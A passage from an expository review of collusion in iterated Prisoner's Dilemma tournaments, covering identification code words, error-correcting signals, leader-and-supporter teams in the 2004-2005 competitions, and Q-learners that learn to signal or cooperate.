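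Other studies trained Q-learners without a team. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) analyzes how a Q-learner that plays against itself can learn win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), simulated Q-learners often cooperated even though they couldn't condition their moves on past play, but they kept switching between cooperation and defection. Because learners can reach cooperative outcomes without any signal or threat of retaliation, cooperation alone doesn't show that agents are signalling. In Goodman's experiment, the evidence for signalling comes from how the agents respond to particular histories, as well as from their success.

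Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Collective Strategies with a Master-slave Mechanism Dominate in Spatial Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, kept the leader and supporter roles but wrote them by hand. Every member starts as a leader and has a 70% chance of becoming a supporter in each generation. This supplies both roles without any learning. Goodman's agents had to learn different roles, and he doesn't report whether the agent that learned first usually became the leader.

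In the closest later experiment, *Winning at Any Cost* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2021) trained three deep Q-learners to play three-player rock paper scissors. A player who beats both others earns 2 points, two players who beat the third earn half a point each, and every loser gets −1 point. In one version, the researchers rewarded two of the agents for the third agent's losses and did not let them exchange messages. The pair can hurt the third agent by playing different moves from each other, because it then cannot beat both of them and earn 2 points.

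The pair did better on average after about five episodes of 300 games each, but the advantage usually disappeared after about 40 episodes, as all three agents approached an average reward of zero. In a few runs the pair kept its advantage. One agent repeated the same move from episode 22 onwards, and its partner played the move that loses to it. The network's input listed each player's past moves separately, so the partners didn't face Goodman's problem of working out whom they were playing.

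## How team members recognise each other by their moves

A supporter can only help its leader if it can tell the leader from everyone else. Since identities are hidden, a team needs an identification sequence, which is a series of opening moves that its members make and outsiders rarely make. These moves also affect the score. A defection meant as a signal can start a cycle of retaliation with tit-for-tat, and cooperating as a signal gives Defector 5 points.

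### Code words

*Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the signals used by the Southampton team that won in 2004. The programmers fixed two code words of L moves in advance, one for the leader and one shared by the supporters. Every member opens with its code word, whatever the opponent does. After L bouts, each player compares the opponent's moves with both code words.

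If a supporter sees the leader's code word, it cooperates for the rest of the match while the leader defects. Two supporters cooperate with each other. A supporter defects against anyone else until the match ends. When the leader plays someone outside the team, it cooperates twice to end any retaliation that its code word started, then plays tit-for-tat.

A sequence of L moves can take 2ᴸ forms, and two of them are code words. If the team picks its code words at random, a stranger's opening matches one of them with probability 2/2ᴸ. The chance of telling a stranger from a teammate is therefore

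P(discrimination) = 1 − 2/2ᴸ

With one move, this probability is zero, because C and D are both code words. It rises to 0.75 with three moves and 0.984 with seven. The formula averages over all possible code words, but some are much worse than others. For example, a code word of all Cs would match tit-for-tat and every other program that never defects first. For the competitions, Rogers and colleagues tested all the candidate code words against 18 standard programs and kept the two that caused the fewest mistakes.

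Longer code words leave fewer bouts for transferring points. In experiments with 200-bout matches and no noise, the leader did best with code words of about seven moves. Its advantage fell quickly with shorter code words, because team members mistook more strangers for teammates, and fell slowly and roughly linearly with longer ones. The best length stayed the same when Rogers and colleagues changed the size of the team or the number of rivals.

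### Noise and error-correcting codes

Noise adds the opposite mistake, in which teammates fail to recognise each other. Let g be the chance that a move comes out reversed. For both players to recognise each other, all 2L moves of the two code words must come out right, so

P(recognition) = (1 − g)²ᴸ

When g is 10%, team members have a 53% chance of recognising each other with three moves and a 23% chance with seven. Three moves worked best in the noisy experiments. A fourth would have cut the chance of mistaking a stranger for a team member from 25% to 12.5%, but also the chance of recognition from 53% to 43%.

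Engineers face the same problem when they send data over an unreliable line, and they solve it by adding redundancy. A player could simply repeat each move of the code word three times, and the receiver could take the majority. With 10% noise, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Error-correcting codes do this more efficiently. They turn a short code word into a longer message from which the receiver can recover the code word even if a few moves are wrong.

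Rogers and colleagues tried a Hamming code, which turns four moves into seven and can correct one error, and a BCH code, which turns five moves into fifteen and can correct three errors. The table compares both codes with plain code words at 10% noise.

| Code | Moves played | Chance of telling a stranger from a teammate | Chance that teammates recognise each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, three moves | 3 | 0.750 | 0.531 |
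| Plain, seven moves | 7 | 0.984 | 0.229 |
| Hamming | 7 | 0.875 | 0.723 |
| BCH | 15 | 0.937 | 0.892 |

Tolerating errors makes it easier for strangers to pass as team members. A plain seven-move code word matches one of the 128 possible sequences. With the Hamming code, each code word also matches the seven sequences that differ from it by one move, so the two code words together match 16 of the 128.

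The BCH message is twice as long as the best code word for matches without noise, but it improved recognition enough to justify the extra bouts. In a team of five, the leader outscored an ordinary tit-for-tat player by 22% with the BCH code and by 14% with the plain three-move code. The Southampton team used the Hamming code in 2004 and the BCH code in 2005. Neither code would fit into Goodman's six-bout matches.

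### Repeating the check

A supporter that mistakes an outsider for its leader is easy to exploit. Rogers and colleagues reduced this risk by giving leaders and supporters different code words. An outsider that copies the supporters' code word gains little, because a supporter expects other supporters to cooperate and starts defecting if they don't. To exploit a supporter, the outsider needs the leader's code word, but supporters never play it and the outsider meets the leader only once in a round robin.

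The team described by Slany and Kienreich, in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, repeats the check throughout the match. Each check takes three bouts:

1. The leader cooperates and the supporter defects.
2. The supporter cooperates, and the leader's move is the first half of a message.
3. The supporter cooperates again, and the leader's move completes the message.

The message determines how many times the leader defects before it checks again: 23 after D D, 16 after C D, 12 after D C and 5 after C C. The supporter cooperates during this time. If the opponent cooperates too early, or fails to cooperate when the next check is due, the supporter defects for the rest of the match.

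Tit-for-tat passes the first bout of this test by accident, because it also opens with C. But in the fourth bout, when a leader would defect, tit-for-tat copies the supporter's last move and cooperates, so the supporter stops helping it. An outsider that passed one check by luck could exploit the supporter for at most 25 bouts before the next check. If the interval between checks were fixed, a program that happened to cooperate at the same rhythm could pass many in a row, so the leader chooses each message at random.

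The leader loses between 5 and 9 points on each check compared with uninterrupted exploitation. It always loses 5 in the first bout, where it scores 0, and it loses 2 more for each C in its message. With random messages, a 200-bout match has room for about 12 checks, and the leader loses roughly 80 of the 1,000 points it could otherwise take. Slany and Kienreich note that the intervals between checks could grow as the match goes on, since an opponent that has passed several checks is very unlikely to be an impostor.

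They also prove that if programs have no limit on their running time, no general procedure can decide from two programs' code whether one will defect while the other cooperates over a given stretch of bouts.

### The learned sequence

Goodman gave his agents no code words. In all the winning teams, the leader learned to open with D and then C. The supporter opens with C and, in the policy Goodman analyses, plays C again in the second bout. The table shows what each teammate sees when it plays these moves against the possible opponents.

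| Opponent | First three moves against the leader | First two moves against the supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C D C | C C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C C C | C C |
| Grudge | C D D | C C |
| Defector | D D D | D D |
| Cooperator | C C C | C C |
| Teammate | C C C | D C |

If the supporter's opponent opens with D, it is either the leader or Defector. A C on the next move rules out Defector. If the leader's opponent opens with C, the leader can rule out only Defector. A second C, straight after the leader's defection, also rules out tit-for-tat and Grudge. The opponent could still be the supporter, tit-for-two-tats or Cooperator.

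The leader doesn't need to tell the supporter, Cooperator and tit-for-two-tats apart. In the six-bout example, it plays D C D C D D against all three, which is the best play against tit-for-two-tats, and earns 26 points from each, or 78 in total. If it also defected in the fourth bout, it would earn 28 each from the supporter and Cooperator but only 20 from tit-for-two-tats, for a total of 76. If it knew which opponent it faced, its total would rise to only 82. The supporter could reveal itself by defecting in the third bout, and the leader could then safely defect to the end, but it would earn 24 points from the match instead of 26.

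Two moves are enough only because the agents know their opponents so well. By the formula for random code words, half of all strangers would pass a two-move check. Goodman's sequence would also fail to distinguish the leader from suspicious tit-for-tat, one of the 18 programs that Rogers and colleagues used. That program opens with D and then copies its opponent's last move, so against the supporter it would play D and then C, as the leader does.

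Handwritten teams have used the same two moves. Handshake, an older program that Li and colleagues describe, opens with D and C, then cooperates with any opponent that did the same and defects against the rest. Both players send the same signal, so it identifies them as teammates but gives neither a special role. Li and colleagues' own team opens with C D C C D and needs a sixth bout, in which the leader cooperates and the supporter defects, before the leader can start to exploit the supporter. In a six-bout match, the leader would have no time to do so. Goodman's leader and supporter save time by playing different moves from the start, so the signal also settles who leads. He notes that they could recognise each other equally well with the signals swapped, but none of the teams learned this because the swapped moves would hurt them against outsiders.

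### What the signal costs

The leader's opening need not lower its score against the five fixed programs. The example leader scores 80 of a possible 85 points against them, and it would score 85 if it restored cooperation with tit-for-tat by ending that match with C, C and D. The opening defection ends all cooperation with Grudge, but the leader makes up for this by exploiting tit-for-two-tats and Cooperator.

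When teammates play each other, the leader loses a few points by signalling. If they knew each other from the start, the leader could defect six times and earn 30 points. Instead, it gives up 2 points by cooperating in the second bout to identify itself, and 2 more by cooperating in the fourth because, as far as it can tell, the supporter might be playing tit-for-two-tats.

The supporter's side of the exchange hurts the team more. Because Defector also opens with D, the supporter cooperates twice before it can tell that its opponent is not the leader. Defector, the team's strongest rival, earns 14 points from the match, compared with 6 if the supporter had defected throughout.

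The supporter could limit this loss by defecting in the second bout, where Goodman's general description of the sequence allows either move. In the example, the leader's score would fall by 1 point and Defector's by 4, so the leader's margin after the handicap would grow from 4 points to 7. Defecting is therefore safer, but it would shrink the prize pot from 550 to 545.

### Conversation or payoffs?

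Goodman interprets the exchange using two principles that the linguist Laurence Horn proposed in 1984: a speaker should say enough to be understood (the Q principle) but no more than necessary (the R principle). The leader's two moves are sufficient to identify it, and Goodman considers them necessary because the supporter would otherwise defect. The supporter's cooperation after a defection narrows its identity to three candidates, which is all the information the leader needs.

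Horn's principles describe this behaviour accurately, but the payoffs also explain it. A signal that is too short loses the prize, and any extra signalling loses points, so agents that learn from reward will tend to settle on a length in between. The payoffs also explain details that Horn's principles don't cover. After the supporter's move in the second bout, the leader still has three candidates: the supporter, plus tit-for-two-tats and Cooperator if the move was C, or tit-for-tat and Grudge if it was D. The two moves are equally informative, so only the points give a reason to prefer one.

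Horn's principles would add more if the agents were also economical with signals that don't affect their scores. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such signals, but some other games do. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen et al., 2024) describes a way to train agents to communicate through actions that either have no effect on the game or all have the same effect. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for instance, players see everyone's cards except their own, and every hint uses up one token. A player's choice of hint can therefore carry a second message without using more tokens.

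The drawback of free signals is that the payoffs don't determine what they should mean. Wang and colleagues address this by giving all agents the same map between messages and actions, which they either fix at random before training or add after the agents have practised with a direct channel. Their agents averaged 24.91 out of 25 points in Hanabi, compared with 23.81 for the best previous learning algorithm. These agents know who their partners are, so they can use the channel to share information about the game instead of identifying themselves.

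Goodman follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining language as signals whose meaning rests on convention alone. The map in Wang and colleagues' system fits this definition well, but the leader's D and C fit it less well because the payoffs favour that opening for a leader and penalise other signals. This also makes agents from separate training runs more likely to arrive at the same sequence.

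### Recognition that nobody designed

The handshakes that Harper and colleagues reported emerged in strategies trained to take over a population. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (2018), Knight, Harper and colleagues trained three programs to do this. At each step of their population model, one program reproduces and its copy replaces a randomly chosen member, until only one type is left. A program's chance of reproducing is proportional to its total score. The trained programs were finite state machines, which move between a fixed number of internal states according to the opponent's moves. During training, each made up half the starting population and faced one of 150 other strategies.

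Two of the three strategies developed an identification sequence that Knight and colleagues had not programmed. One opens with C C D and cooperates with opponents that do the same, but it retaliates if they defect later. The other plays C D D against its own copies before cooperating with them.

They attribute the signals to the training objective, since similar programs trained to maximise points did not develop them. The third machine makes this less certain, because it had the same objective but learned no identification sequence. Its training also differed, with a smaller population, 1% noise and half as many states. The objective probably encouraged recognition but did not guarantee it.

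Recognition made the machines hard to displace. When a single invader entered a population of 14, the machine that opens with C C D kept control in 99.7% of cases on average, and the one that plays C D D did so in 99.5%. The third machine kept control in 95.9%. If the strategies had made no difference, the figure would have been 92.9%, or 13 in 14. The machines with identification sequences were worse at invading other populations, where they seldom met copies of themselves and the early defection still hurt them.

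Both sequences begin with C, whereas that of Goodman's leader begins with D. Knight and colleagues explain that an identification sequence needs at least one D, because a string of Cs could come from any friendly program. They advise against defecting in the first bout, because some strategies punish that especially harshly. Their machines played 200-bout matches against a large and varied field. An early D was much less risky for Goodman's agents, because their matches were short and only one of their five opponents never forgives a defection.

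Biologists and economists had studied the advantage of such signals much earlier. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, considers a population stuck in a stable pattern of behaviour that is worse for everyone than another stable pattern. He introduces a mutant that can send a signal, the "secret handshake", without lowering its payoff. The mutants switch to the better pattern when they meet each other and keep the old one with everyone else, so they do at least as well as the rest and can spread. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, however, they cooperate only for a time, because mutual cooperation is not stable.

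Imitation can break down such cooperation. *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (Wiseman and Yilankaya, 1999) models a population of defectors in which mutants with a handshake that lowers their own payoff appear and spread. Other mutants then copy the handshake and defect against anyone who trusts it, and cooperation collapses until mutants with a new handshake arrive. As mutations become very rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. The journal version claims only that it cooperates "a positive fraction of the time". Cooperation does better when it yields a much higher payoff than mutual defection and when exploiting a cooperator adds little.

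Goodman's agents never faced imitators, because their five opponents cannot learn the signal. Once an opponent has played D and then C, his supporter cooperates whatever the opponent does next. An outsider could exploit this by playing those two moves and then defecting four times, which would earn it 28 points, more than the leader gets. If Defector did this against the supporter and played its other matches as before, it would finish the example tournament with 98 points to the leader's 88, and the team would win nothing.

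## How supporters move points to a leader

A supporter that has recognised its leader can widen the leader's lead in two ways. It cooperates while the leader defects, so the leader gets 5 points a bout instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. It also defects against everyone outside the team, so a rival that would have cooperated soon retaliates and then gets 1 point a bout instead of 3.

Over a 200-bout match, leaving out the opening moves, the leader scores 1,000 points against a supporter, and a rival that retaliates scores about 200. Each supporter therefore puts the leader 800 points ahead of every such rival. If the supporter cooperated with rivals instead of defecting, the lead would be 400. Letting the leader exploit it and defecting against rivals add equally to the lead because T − R and R − P both equal 2. The supporter scores nothing against the leader and only about 1 point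 a bout against outsiders that retaliate.

### The first teams

Wolfgang Slany entered a team of this kind in a competition in 1988, and Slany and Kienreich know of no earlier one. In 1993 Jean-Paul Delahaye and Philippe Mathieu published a version in which the supporters didn't need to recognise anyone. As Rogers and colleagues describe it, players could leave a match at any time and collect 2 points for each remaining bout. The supporters defected for the first 50 bouts and then cooperated to the end, whoever they were playing.

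Most programs left early, since leaving earned 2 points a bout and mutual defection earned only 1. The leader stayed until at least the fiftieth bout to find out whether its opponent was a supporter, and exploited it if so. With the usual payoffs, a leader that defected throughout a 200-bout match would score 800 points against a supporter, twice what it would get by leaving at the start. If it waited 50 bouts against an opponent that never stopped defecting, it would lose only 50 points compared with leaving at the start. The supporters did badly, but the leader won consistently.

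Teams became common after the organisers of the 2004 competition invited researchers to enter more than one program. The new supporters identified opponents by their opening moves and treated the leader differently from everyone else, so they no longer depended on rivals giving up early.

### Four kinds of group

Slany and Kienreich sort teams by how members treat one another and how they treat outsiders. In teams they call democracies, the members are equals that cooperate with one another, while in empires they serve a leader that exploits them. Either kind of team may be peaceful towards outsiders, playing a good individual strategy, or hostile, always defecting.

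To rank the four types, they make some simplifying assumptions:

- Matches are long enough that the cost of recognition doesn't matter.
- Leaders and peaceful members play the best individual strategy against outsiders.
- Players of that strategy average R, or 3 points a bout, with one another.
- Anyone who meets a hostile member from another group averages P, or 1 point a bout.

The field has n players, each of which also plays a copy of itself. Each group has either m members or m supporters plus a leader. Slany and Kienreich compare the types in pairs, but the table applies their assumptions to a field with one group of each type. It adds up a player's average points per bout over all its opponents.

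| Type of group | Points of the leader or of each equal | With n = 100 and m = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader with hostile supporters | Tm + R(n − 2m) + Pm | 300 |
| Leader with peaceful supporters | Tm + R(n − 3m) + 2Pm | 280 |
| Peaceful equals | R(n − 2m) + 2Pm | 260 |
| Hostile equals | Rm + P(n − m) | 120 |

The leader with peaceful supporters beats the peaceful equals by (T − R)m, or 20 points, because its ten supporters each give it 5 points a bout instead of 3. The leader with hostile supporters gets the same amount from its own supporters, but it finishes (R − P)m, or 20 points, ahead of the leader with peaceful supporters. Its supporters lower the other leader's score, while the peaceful supporters don't lower its own.

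Without a leader, each hostile member loses 2 points a bout against every outsider that would have cooperated, while each outsider loses 2 points only against the hostile members. If no other group is hostile, each of the m hostile members scores Rm + P(n − m), and each of the n − m outsiders scores R(n − m) + Pm. The hostile members score more than the outsiders only if they make up more than half of the n players.

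Slany and Kienreich write that these advantages can become arbitrarily large as matches get longer. This is true of the gap in total points, but the ratio between the two leaders' scores stays at 300 to 280 regardless of match length.

They also argue that hostile equals can beat a leader if they outnumber its supporters by more than two to one. Their proof gives the equals 3 points a bout against ordinary players, even though the equals are supposed to defect against them, so the result holds only when the field has no ordinary players. In a field of 100 with ten hostile supporters, the equals would need 56 members rather than 21.

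### How many supporters a weak leader needs

A leader with enough supporters can win even if it plays worse than the best individual. Suppose the best individual averages A points a bout against players outside the team and the leader averages only B. With peaceful supporters, the leader's total is B(n − m) + Tm and the individual's is An. The leader wins if

m > n · (A − B) / (T − B)

With hostile supporters, the individual's total falls to A(n − m) + Pm, and the condition becomes

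m > n · (A − B) / (T − B − P + A)

Take A = 3, B = 2.5, T = 5 and P = 1. The first fraction is 0.5/2.5, so peaceful supporters must make up more than 20% of the field. The second is 0.5/4.5, so hostile supporters must make up more than about 11%. In a field of 100, the leader needs 21 peaceful supporters or 12 hostile ones. With 12 hostile supporters it wins 280 to 276, and with 11 it loses 277.5 to 278.

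### Teams of two to five

Rogers and colleagues tested small teams against 18 rivals in 200-bout matches. One member of each team, the leader, played tit-for-tat against outsiders. They chose tit-for-tat because researchers understand it well, even though it was not the best strategy among those competing. The strongest rival in the noisy tournaments was usually Gradual, which retaliates for longer each time its opponent defects.

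The next table gives their results at 10% noise, averaged over 1,000 tournaments. The team used the 15-move error-correcting code.

| Team members | Leader's score relative to tit-for-tat | Leader's points per bout | Gradual's points per bout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.062 | 2.344 | 2.347 |
| 3 | 1.120 | 2.427 | 2.298 |
| 4 | 1.173 | 2.503 | 2.256 |
| 5 | 1.221 | 2.568 | 2.218 |

As the team grew from two members to five, the leader gained 0.224 points a bout and Gradual lost 0.129, so the leader's gain accounted for nearly two-thirds of the change in the gap between them. In Slany and Kienreich's model, the leader's gain and the rivals' loss are equal, but the model assumes that rivals average 3 points with one another. Noise disrupts cooperation, and these rivals averaged between 2.0 and 2.4, so they had less to lose from a supporter's defections and the leader had more to gain from the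 points its supporters gave it.

The team's chance of winning rose steeply with the first few supporters:

| Noise | Two members | Three members | Four members | Five members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 36% | 83% | 90% |
| 5% | 43% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| 10% | 48% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 15% | 44% | 79% | 91% | 93% |
| 20% | 36% | 69% | 87% | 93% |

The paper's text beside this table gives different figures for the two-member team, 3.4% without noise and 70.2% at 20% noise. The values in the table are more likely to be right because the paper repeats all four results for 10% noise in a later comparison.

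These experiments test Slany and Kienreich's formula for hostile supporters. Without a team or noise, the best of the 18 rivals averaged 2.888 points a bout and tit-for-tat averaged 2.647. With these averages, the formula requires supporters to make up 5.7% of the field, slightly more than one program in 20. In the noise-free tournaments, the team never won with a single supporter. Two should have been enough, but the team won only 36% of the time with two and 83% with three. The formula leaves out the points the team loses while playing its opening code, which probably explains some of the shortfall.

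The two-member team does even better with noise, winning 48% of its tournaments when one move in ten is reversed. At that noise level, exploiting a supporter yields an average of 4.41 points a bout instead of 5, and mutual defection yields 1.29 instead of 1. Without a team in the field, Gradual averaged 2.410 and tit-for-tat 2.245. With these values the threshold is 5.0%, or almost exactly one supporter in a field of 20.

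Noise also improved the supporters' rankings. Rogers and colleagues cite earlier work in which supporters did poorly in noise-free tournaments, but in their own noisy tournaments with four or five team members, every supporter outscored every rival. Ordinary programs struggled to keep cooperating after accidental defections, while supporters that had recognised one another cooperated whatever happened next. The points supporters gained from one another more than made up for those they gave the leader.

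### The 2004 competition

The first league of the 2004 competition had 223 programs and no noise. In the top scores that Slany and Kienreich reprint, Southampton's best leader has 117,057 points, followed by two more Southampton programs with 110,611 and 110,511. The best non-team entry, grim trigger, scored 100,611, so the winner was about 16% ahead of it. Rogers and colleagues give a margin of 13% over the next competitor, possibly for the league with noise, which they also won.

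Grim trigger beat Slany and Kienreich's individual entry, Omega tit-for-tat, by only 7 points after playing 0.92% more bouts. It probably ranked high because of the supporters in the tournament. Against a program that always defects, grim trigger loses points only once, while a more forgiving program keeps trying to restore cooperation and loses points each time.

Accounts of the Southampton entry differ. *New Tack Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (Grossman, 2004, Wired) reported that the university submitted 60 programs, with three at the top of the table and many at the bottom. The team's paper describes four teams of 28, or 112 programs, just over half the field. Slany and Kienreich also counted 112, but suspected that most worked as a single group. They concluded that their own design was far more efficient and would have won with an equal number of programs.

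The winning score fits four separate teams better than one group of supporters all helping the same leader. Under Slany and Kienreich's assumptions, with 200 bouts a match, a leader helped by its own 27 supporters and opposed by the other 81 would score about 112,000 points. If all 108 supporters helped it, it would score 177,000.

Slany and Kienreich's leader, the Godfather, scored 96,291 points with fewer than ten team members. They had also submitted an "Emperor" with 11,110 numbered clones as supporters, but the organisers admitted only one clone. Slany and Kienreich calculated that each extra supporter would have given the Godfather 1,000 points and each rival 200, a net gain of 800. The Godfather finished 20,766 points behind the winner, so by this estimate 26 more supporters would have been enough to overtake the winner.

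Nick Jennings, who led the Southampton team, told Grossman that the team had entered far too many programs and would have won with around 20. The University of Southampton quoted him as saying that the solution "beats the standard tit-for-tat strategy", but the winning leader played tit-for-tat against opponents it didn't recognise. Its advantage over an ordinary tit-for-tat player came from its teammates. Graham Kendall, the organiser, said the rules allowed such teams, but that multiple entries made it hard to tell whether the approach would have beaten tit-for-tat in the original format.

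### The 2005 competition

In 2005 the organisers limited each entrant to 20 programs, and more entrants entered teams. Slany and Kienreich's Godfather won the noise-free league. Three teams held three of the top four places in that league.

The Southampton leader won the league with 10% noise, but by a smaller margin than in 2004. Au and Nau (2006), in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, report that it averaged 433.8 points a match over five runs. Jia-wei Li's leader came second with 414.1. Au and Nau's program came third with 408.0, the highest score of any program without supporters. It builds a model of its opponent during the match. When a move doesn't fit the model, the program waits a few bouts to check whether the move was an accident before retaliating.

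Ordinary tit-for-tat averaged 388.2 and came 33rd of 165. The Southampton leader used tit-for-tat against outsiders, so comparing the two scores shows that its 19 supporters raised its score by about 12%. In the earlier experiments, two supporters in a field of 21 also raised the leader's score by 12%.

Au and Nau recorded how often each combination of moves occurred in matches between leaders and their own supporters. The last column below shows these frequencies converted into points.

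| Leader | Supporter cooperated and leader defected | Both defected | Leader's points per bout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton | 64% | 20% | 3.8 |
| Li | 47% | 38% | 3.0 |
| Godfather | 10% | 77% | 1.3 |

Li's leader got no more from its supporters than it would have got from steady mutual cooperation. The Godfather, whose team won the noise-free league, got hardly more from its supporters than it would have from mutual defection. Its supporters stop helping for the rest of the match after one unexpected move, and with 10% noise such a move soon occurs, so the Godfather loses most of the benefit of having them.

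Hostility toward outside programs takes less coordination, and all three teams achieved it. Their supporters defected in about 86% of bouts against programs outside the three teams. Those programs averaged about 1.2 points a bout against supporters, compared with 2.2 against one another. Across the whole competition, the teams reduced the share of bouts with mutual cooperation from 31% to 13%.

Au (2006), in *An Analysis of Derived Belief Strategy's Performance*, estimated how many supporters the leaders had needed. He removed equal numbers of randomly chosen supporters from the three teams and recalculated everyone's average from the remaining matches. This is a fair test because no program carried information between matches. Removing three supporters per team put Au and Nau's program ahead of Li's leader, and removing nine put it ahead of the Southampton leader.

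For every supporter removed from each team, Au and Nau's program gained 3.9 points a match and the Southampton leader only 0.33. At each step, the program faced three fewer hostile opponents, whereas the leader faced two fewer and also lost a supporter that had been giving it points.

Members of the Southampton team averaged 379.9 points a match and members of Li's team 351.7, both well below Au and Nau's 408.0. In the smaller experiments by Rogers and colleagues, the average member of a team of three or more had outscored every rival. The noisy 2005 league had three hostile teams, with 60 of the 165 programs between them, and each team's supporters also held down the other teams' scores.

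### The learned supporter

Goodman's trained supporter does both jobs that earlier programmers coded by hand. It cooperates throughout its match with the leader and does so with no other player. It is one of seven players, or 14% of the field, about the same share as three supporters among 22 players in the experiments of Rogers and colleagues.

Goodman's supporter appears to be less hostile than the handwritten supporters, which always defect against outsiders. He describes it as mainly cooperative, but says it defects against outsiders enough to stop them from winning. The prizes in the two settings encourage this difference. In 2004 and 2005 only the ranking counted, so a team lost nothing by lowering a rival's score more than necessary. In Goodman's setting the winners share the whole pot, so needless defections shrink their prize.

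In the six-bout example, the supporter could cooperate throughout with the four opponents that open with C and turn hostile only towards Defector. The leader would still win, with 88 points after the handicap, compared with Grudge's 86. The pot would grow from 550 points to 603, and each teammate would receive 301.5 instead of 275. But the leader's margin would shrink from 4 points to 2.

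## Why training swings between winning and losing

A supporter that gives away more points earns its team a larger prize, until it gives away too many and the team gets nothing. This sharp drop in reward is one reason the five training runs that Goodman plots often switch between winning and losing over 20,000 episodes. The other is that each agent learns alongside a partner whose play keeps changing.

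### The cliff in the reward

In the six-bout example, if the supporter conceded to Defector once more, the pot would rise from 550 points to 553, but Defector would tie the leader at 88, so each member's reward would fall from 275 to zero.

If the leader had been one point further ahead, the same concession would have raised each reward to 276.5. The team is therefore risking 275 points to gain 1.5, which raises its expected reward only if the concession loses the tournament less than about once in 184 times.

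A winning team improves its result by letting other players do better. Goodman writes that narrowing its lead also helps, but it does not. The supporter can give points to Cooperator, which has no prospect of winning, without reducing the lead over Defector. But it soon runs out of programs it can safely help, and giving points to any others strengthens programs near the top. For example, the supporter that cooperates with every program that opens with C brings Grudge to within 2 points of the leader.

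When the margin is this small, even a good policy sometimes loses because of random moves. In the original example, the team loses the tournament if the leader accidentally cooperates with Defector even once in the six bouts, or if the supporter does so in any of the last four. If both agents explore with probability 0.01, and half of their random moves match their policies anyway, at least one of these ten possible accidents happens in about 5% of tournaments.

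A single loss can also disrupt what an agent has learned. Suppose, for simplicity, that the entry for a move tracks the agent's whole reward and is 275, while the entry for the alternative is 274. After one lost tournament, five replayed updates at the minimum learning rate of 0.03 lower the first entry to about 236. The agent now prefers the alternative, even if the first move had nothing to do with the loss. The same can happen in every state the agent visited in that tournament. Bringing the first entry back to within 1.5 points of 275 would take 22 wins with the original move, which the agent now makes only when it explores.

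A fixed prize for winning would remove the reason to approach the cliff but leave the cliff in place, and Goodman did not test one. His lone learner faces the cliff without a changing partner, but he shows only its policy at three points in training, not how often it won in between. We therefore can't tell from his results how much each cause contributes to the swings.

### A partner that also learns

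Two changes that each help the team on their own can make it lose the tournament when combined. The next table shows one change by each teammate in the six-bout example.

| Change | Leader after handicap | Best outsider | Pot | Reward per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | Defector, 84 | 550 | 275 |
| Leader cooperates with Grudge in the last bout | 87 | Defector, 84 | 553 | 276.5 |
| Supporter always cooperates with programs that open with C | 88 | Grudge, 86 | 603 | 301.5 |
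| Both changes | 87 | Grudge, 90 | 606 | 0 |

If both agents learn at the same time, each may find an improvement while the other is still playing its old policy. Both then switch, and Grudge wins. This gives both agents evidence against their new moves, so they may switch back together. They can repeat this cycle even though they want the same outcome.

Taking turns prevents this. If the supporter changes first, the leader discovers on its turn that conceding a point to Grudge now loses the tournament, so it keeps its old move. Since both members receive the same reward, a change that actually raises the learner's reward also raises its partner's. If the agents made only such changes, the team could never return to an earlier pair of policies. The number of policies is finite, so training would eventually stop at a pair that neither agent could improve alone. That pair may not be the best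 one. For example, if the leader had changed first, the supporter's much more valuable change would then have lost the tournament.

With perfect learning, then, turns would end the swings. Goodman's agents took turns and still swung, which points to the parts of the problem that turns don't solve:

- The learner judges its moves from noisy results, and its table doesn't include the tournament standings.
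- It has to explore, and some of its experiments take the team over the edge.
- When its turn begins, its table still describes the partner as it was 300 episodes earlier. The agent corrects only the entries for states that it visits again.
- A learner that has done its job well leaves the team with a thin lead, and its partner then starts exploring from there.

Goodman doesn't report a run in which both agents learned at once, so the benefit of turns is unknown.

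### Two Q-learners without a team

The ordinary repeated game has no prize, so it shows what happens when two Q-learners only have to adapt to each other. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues study a simple version with no final bout and a discount factor γ below 1. The agent remembers only the previous bout, so it has four states. It plays against itself, and both players choose their moves from the same Q-table.

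A policy is a fixed point if an agent that has learned the correct values against a copy of that policy would keep playing it. Only three of the 16 possible policies can be fixed points: always defect, grim trigger, and win-stay/lose-shift. The table lists their moves and those of lose-shift, a fourth policy that the agent passes through during training.

| Own move, partner's move in the last bout | Always defect | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Lose-shift |
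|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | D | C | C | D |
| C, D | D | D | D | D |
| D, C | D | D | D | D |
| D, D | D | D | C | C |

Tit-for-tat is missing because, against a partner that also plays it, it makes different moves in two situations where the same move is best. If the agent has just cooperated, its partner will cooperate next, whatever the partner did last time. The agent therefore faces the same choice after C, C as after C, D (its own move is listed first), but tit-for-tat cooperates after the first and defects after the second.

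#### From defection to cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues prove that the agent can start out always defecting and still learn to cooperate, provided that its initial estimates are optimistic. Write Q(DD, C) for the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection, and so on. In the version without exploration, the first state is mutual defection and the starting table favours D in every state. The initial values must also satisfy

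P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < (P + γR)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

and Q(DD, D) must be lower than Q(CC, C). The outer limits are the values of permanent mutual defection and permanent mutual cooperation. The middle one is the value of alternating between the two, starting with defection.

For example, let R be 3, P be 1 and γ be 0.6. The three limits are then 2.5, 4.375 and 7.5. Suppose that after mutual defection the agent starts with an estimate of 4 for C and 5 for D, and that after mutual cooperation it starts with 6 for C and 7 for D. Learning takes place in three steps:

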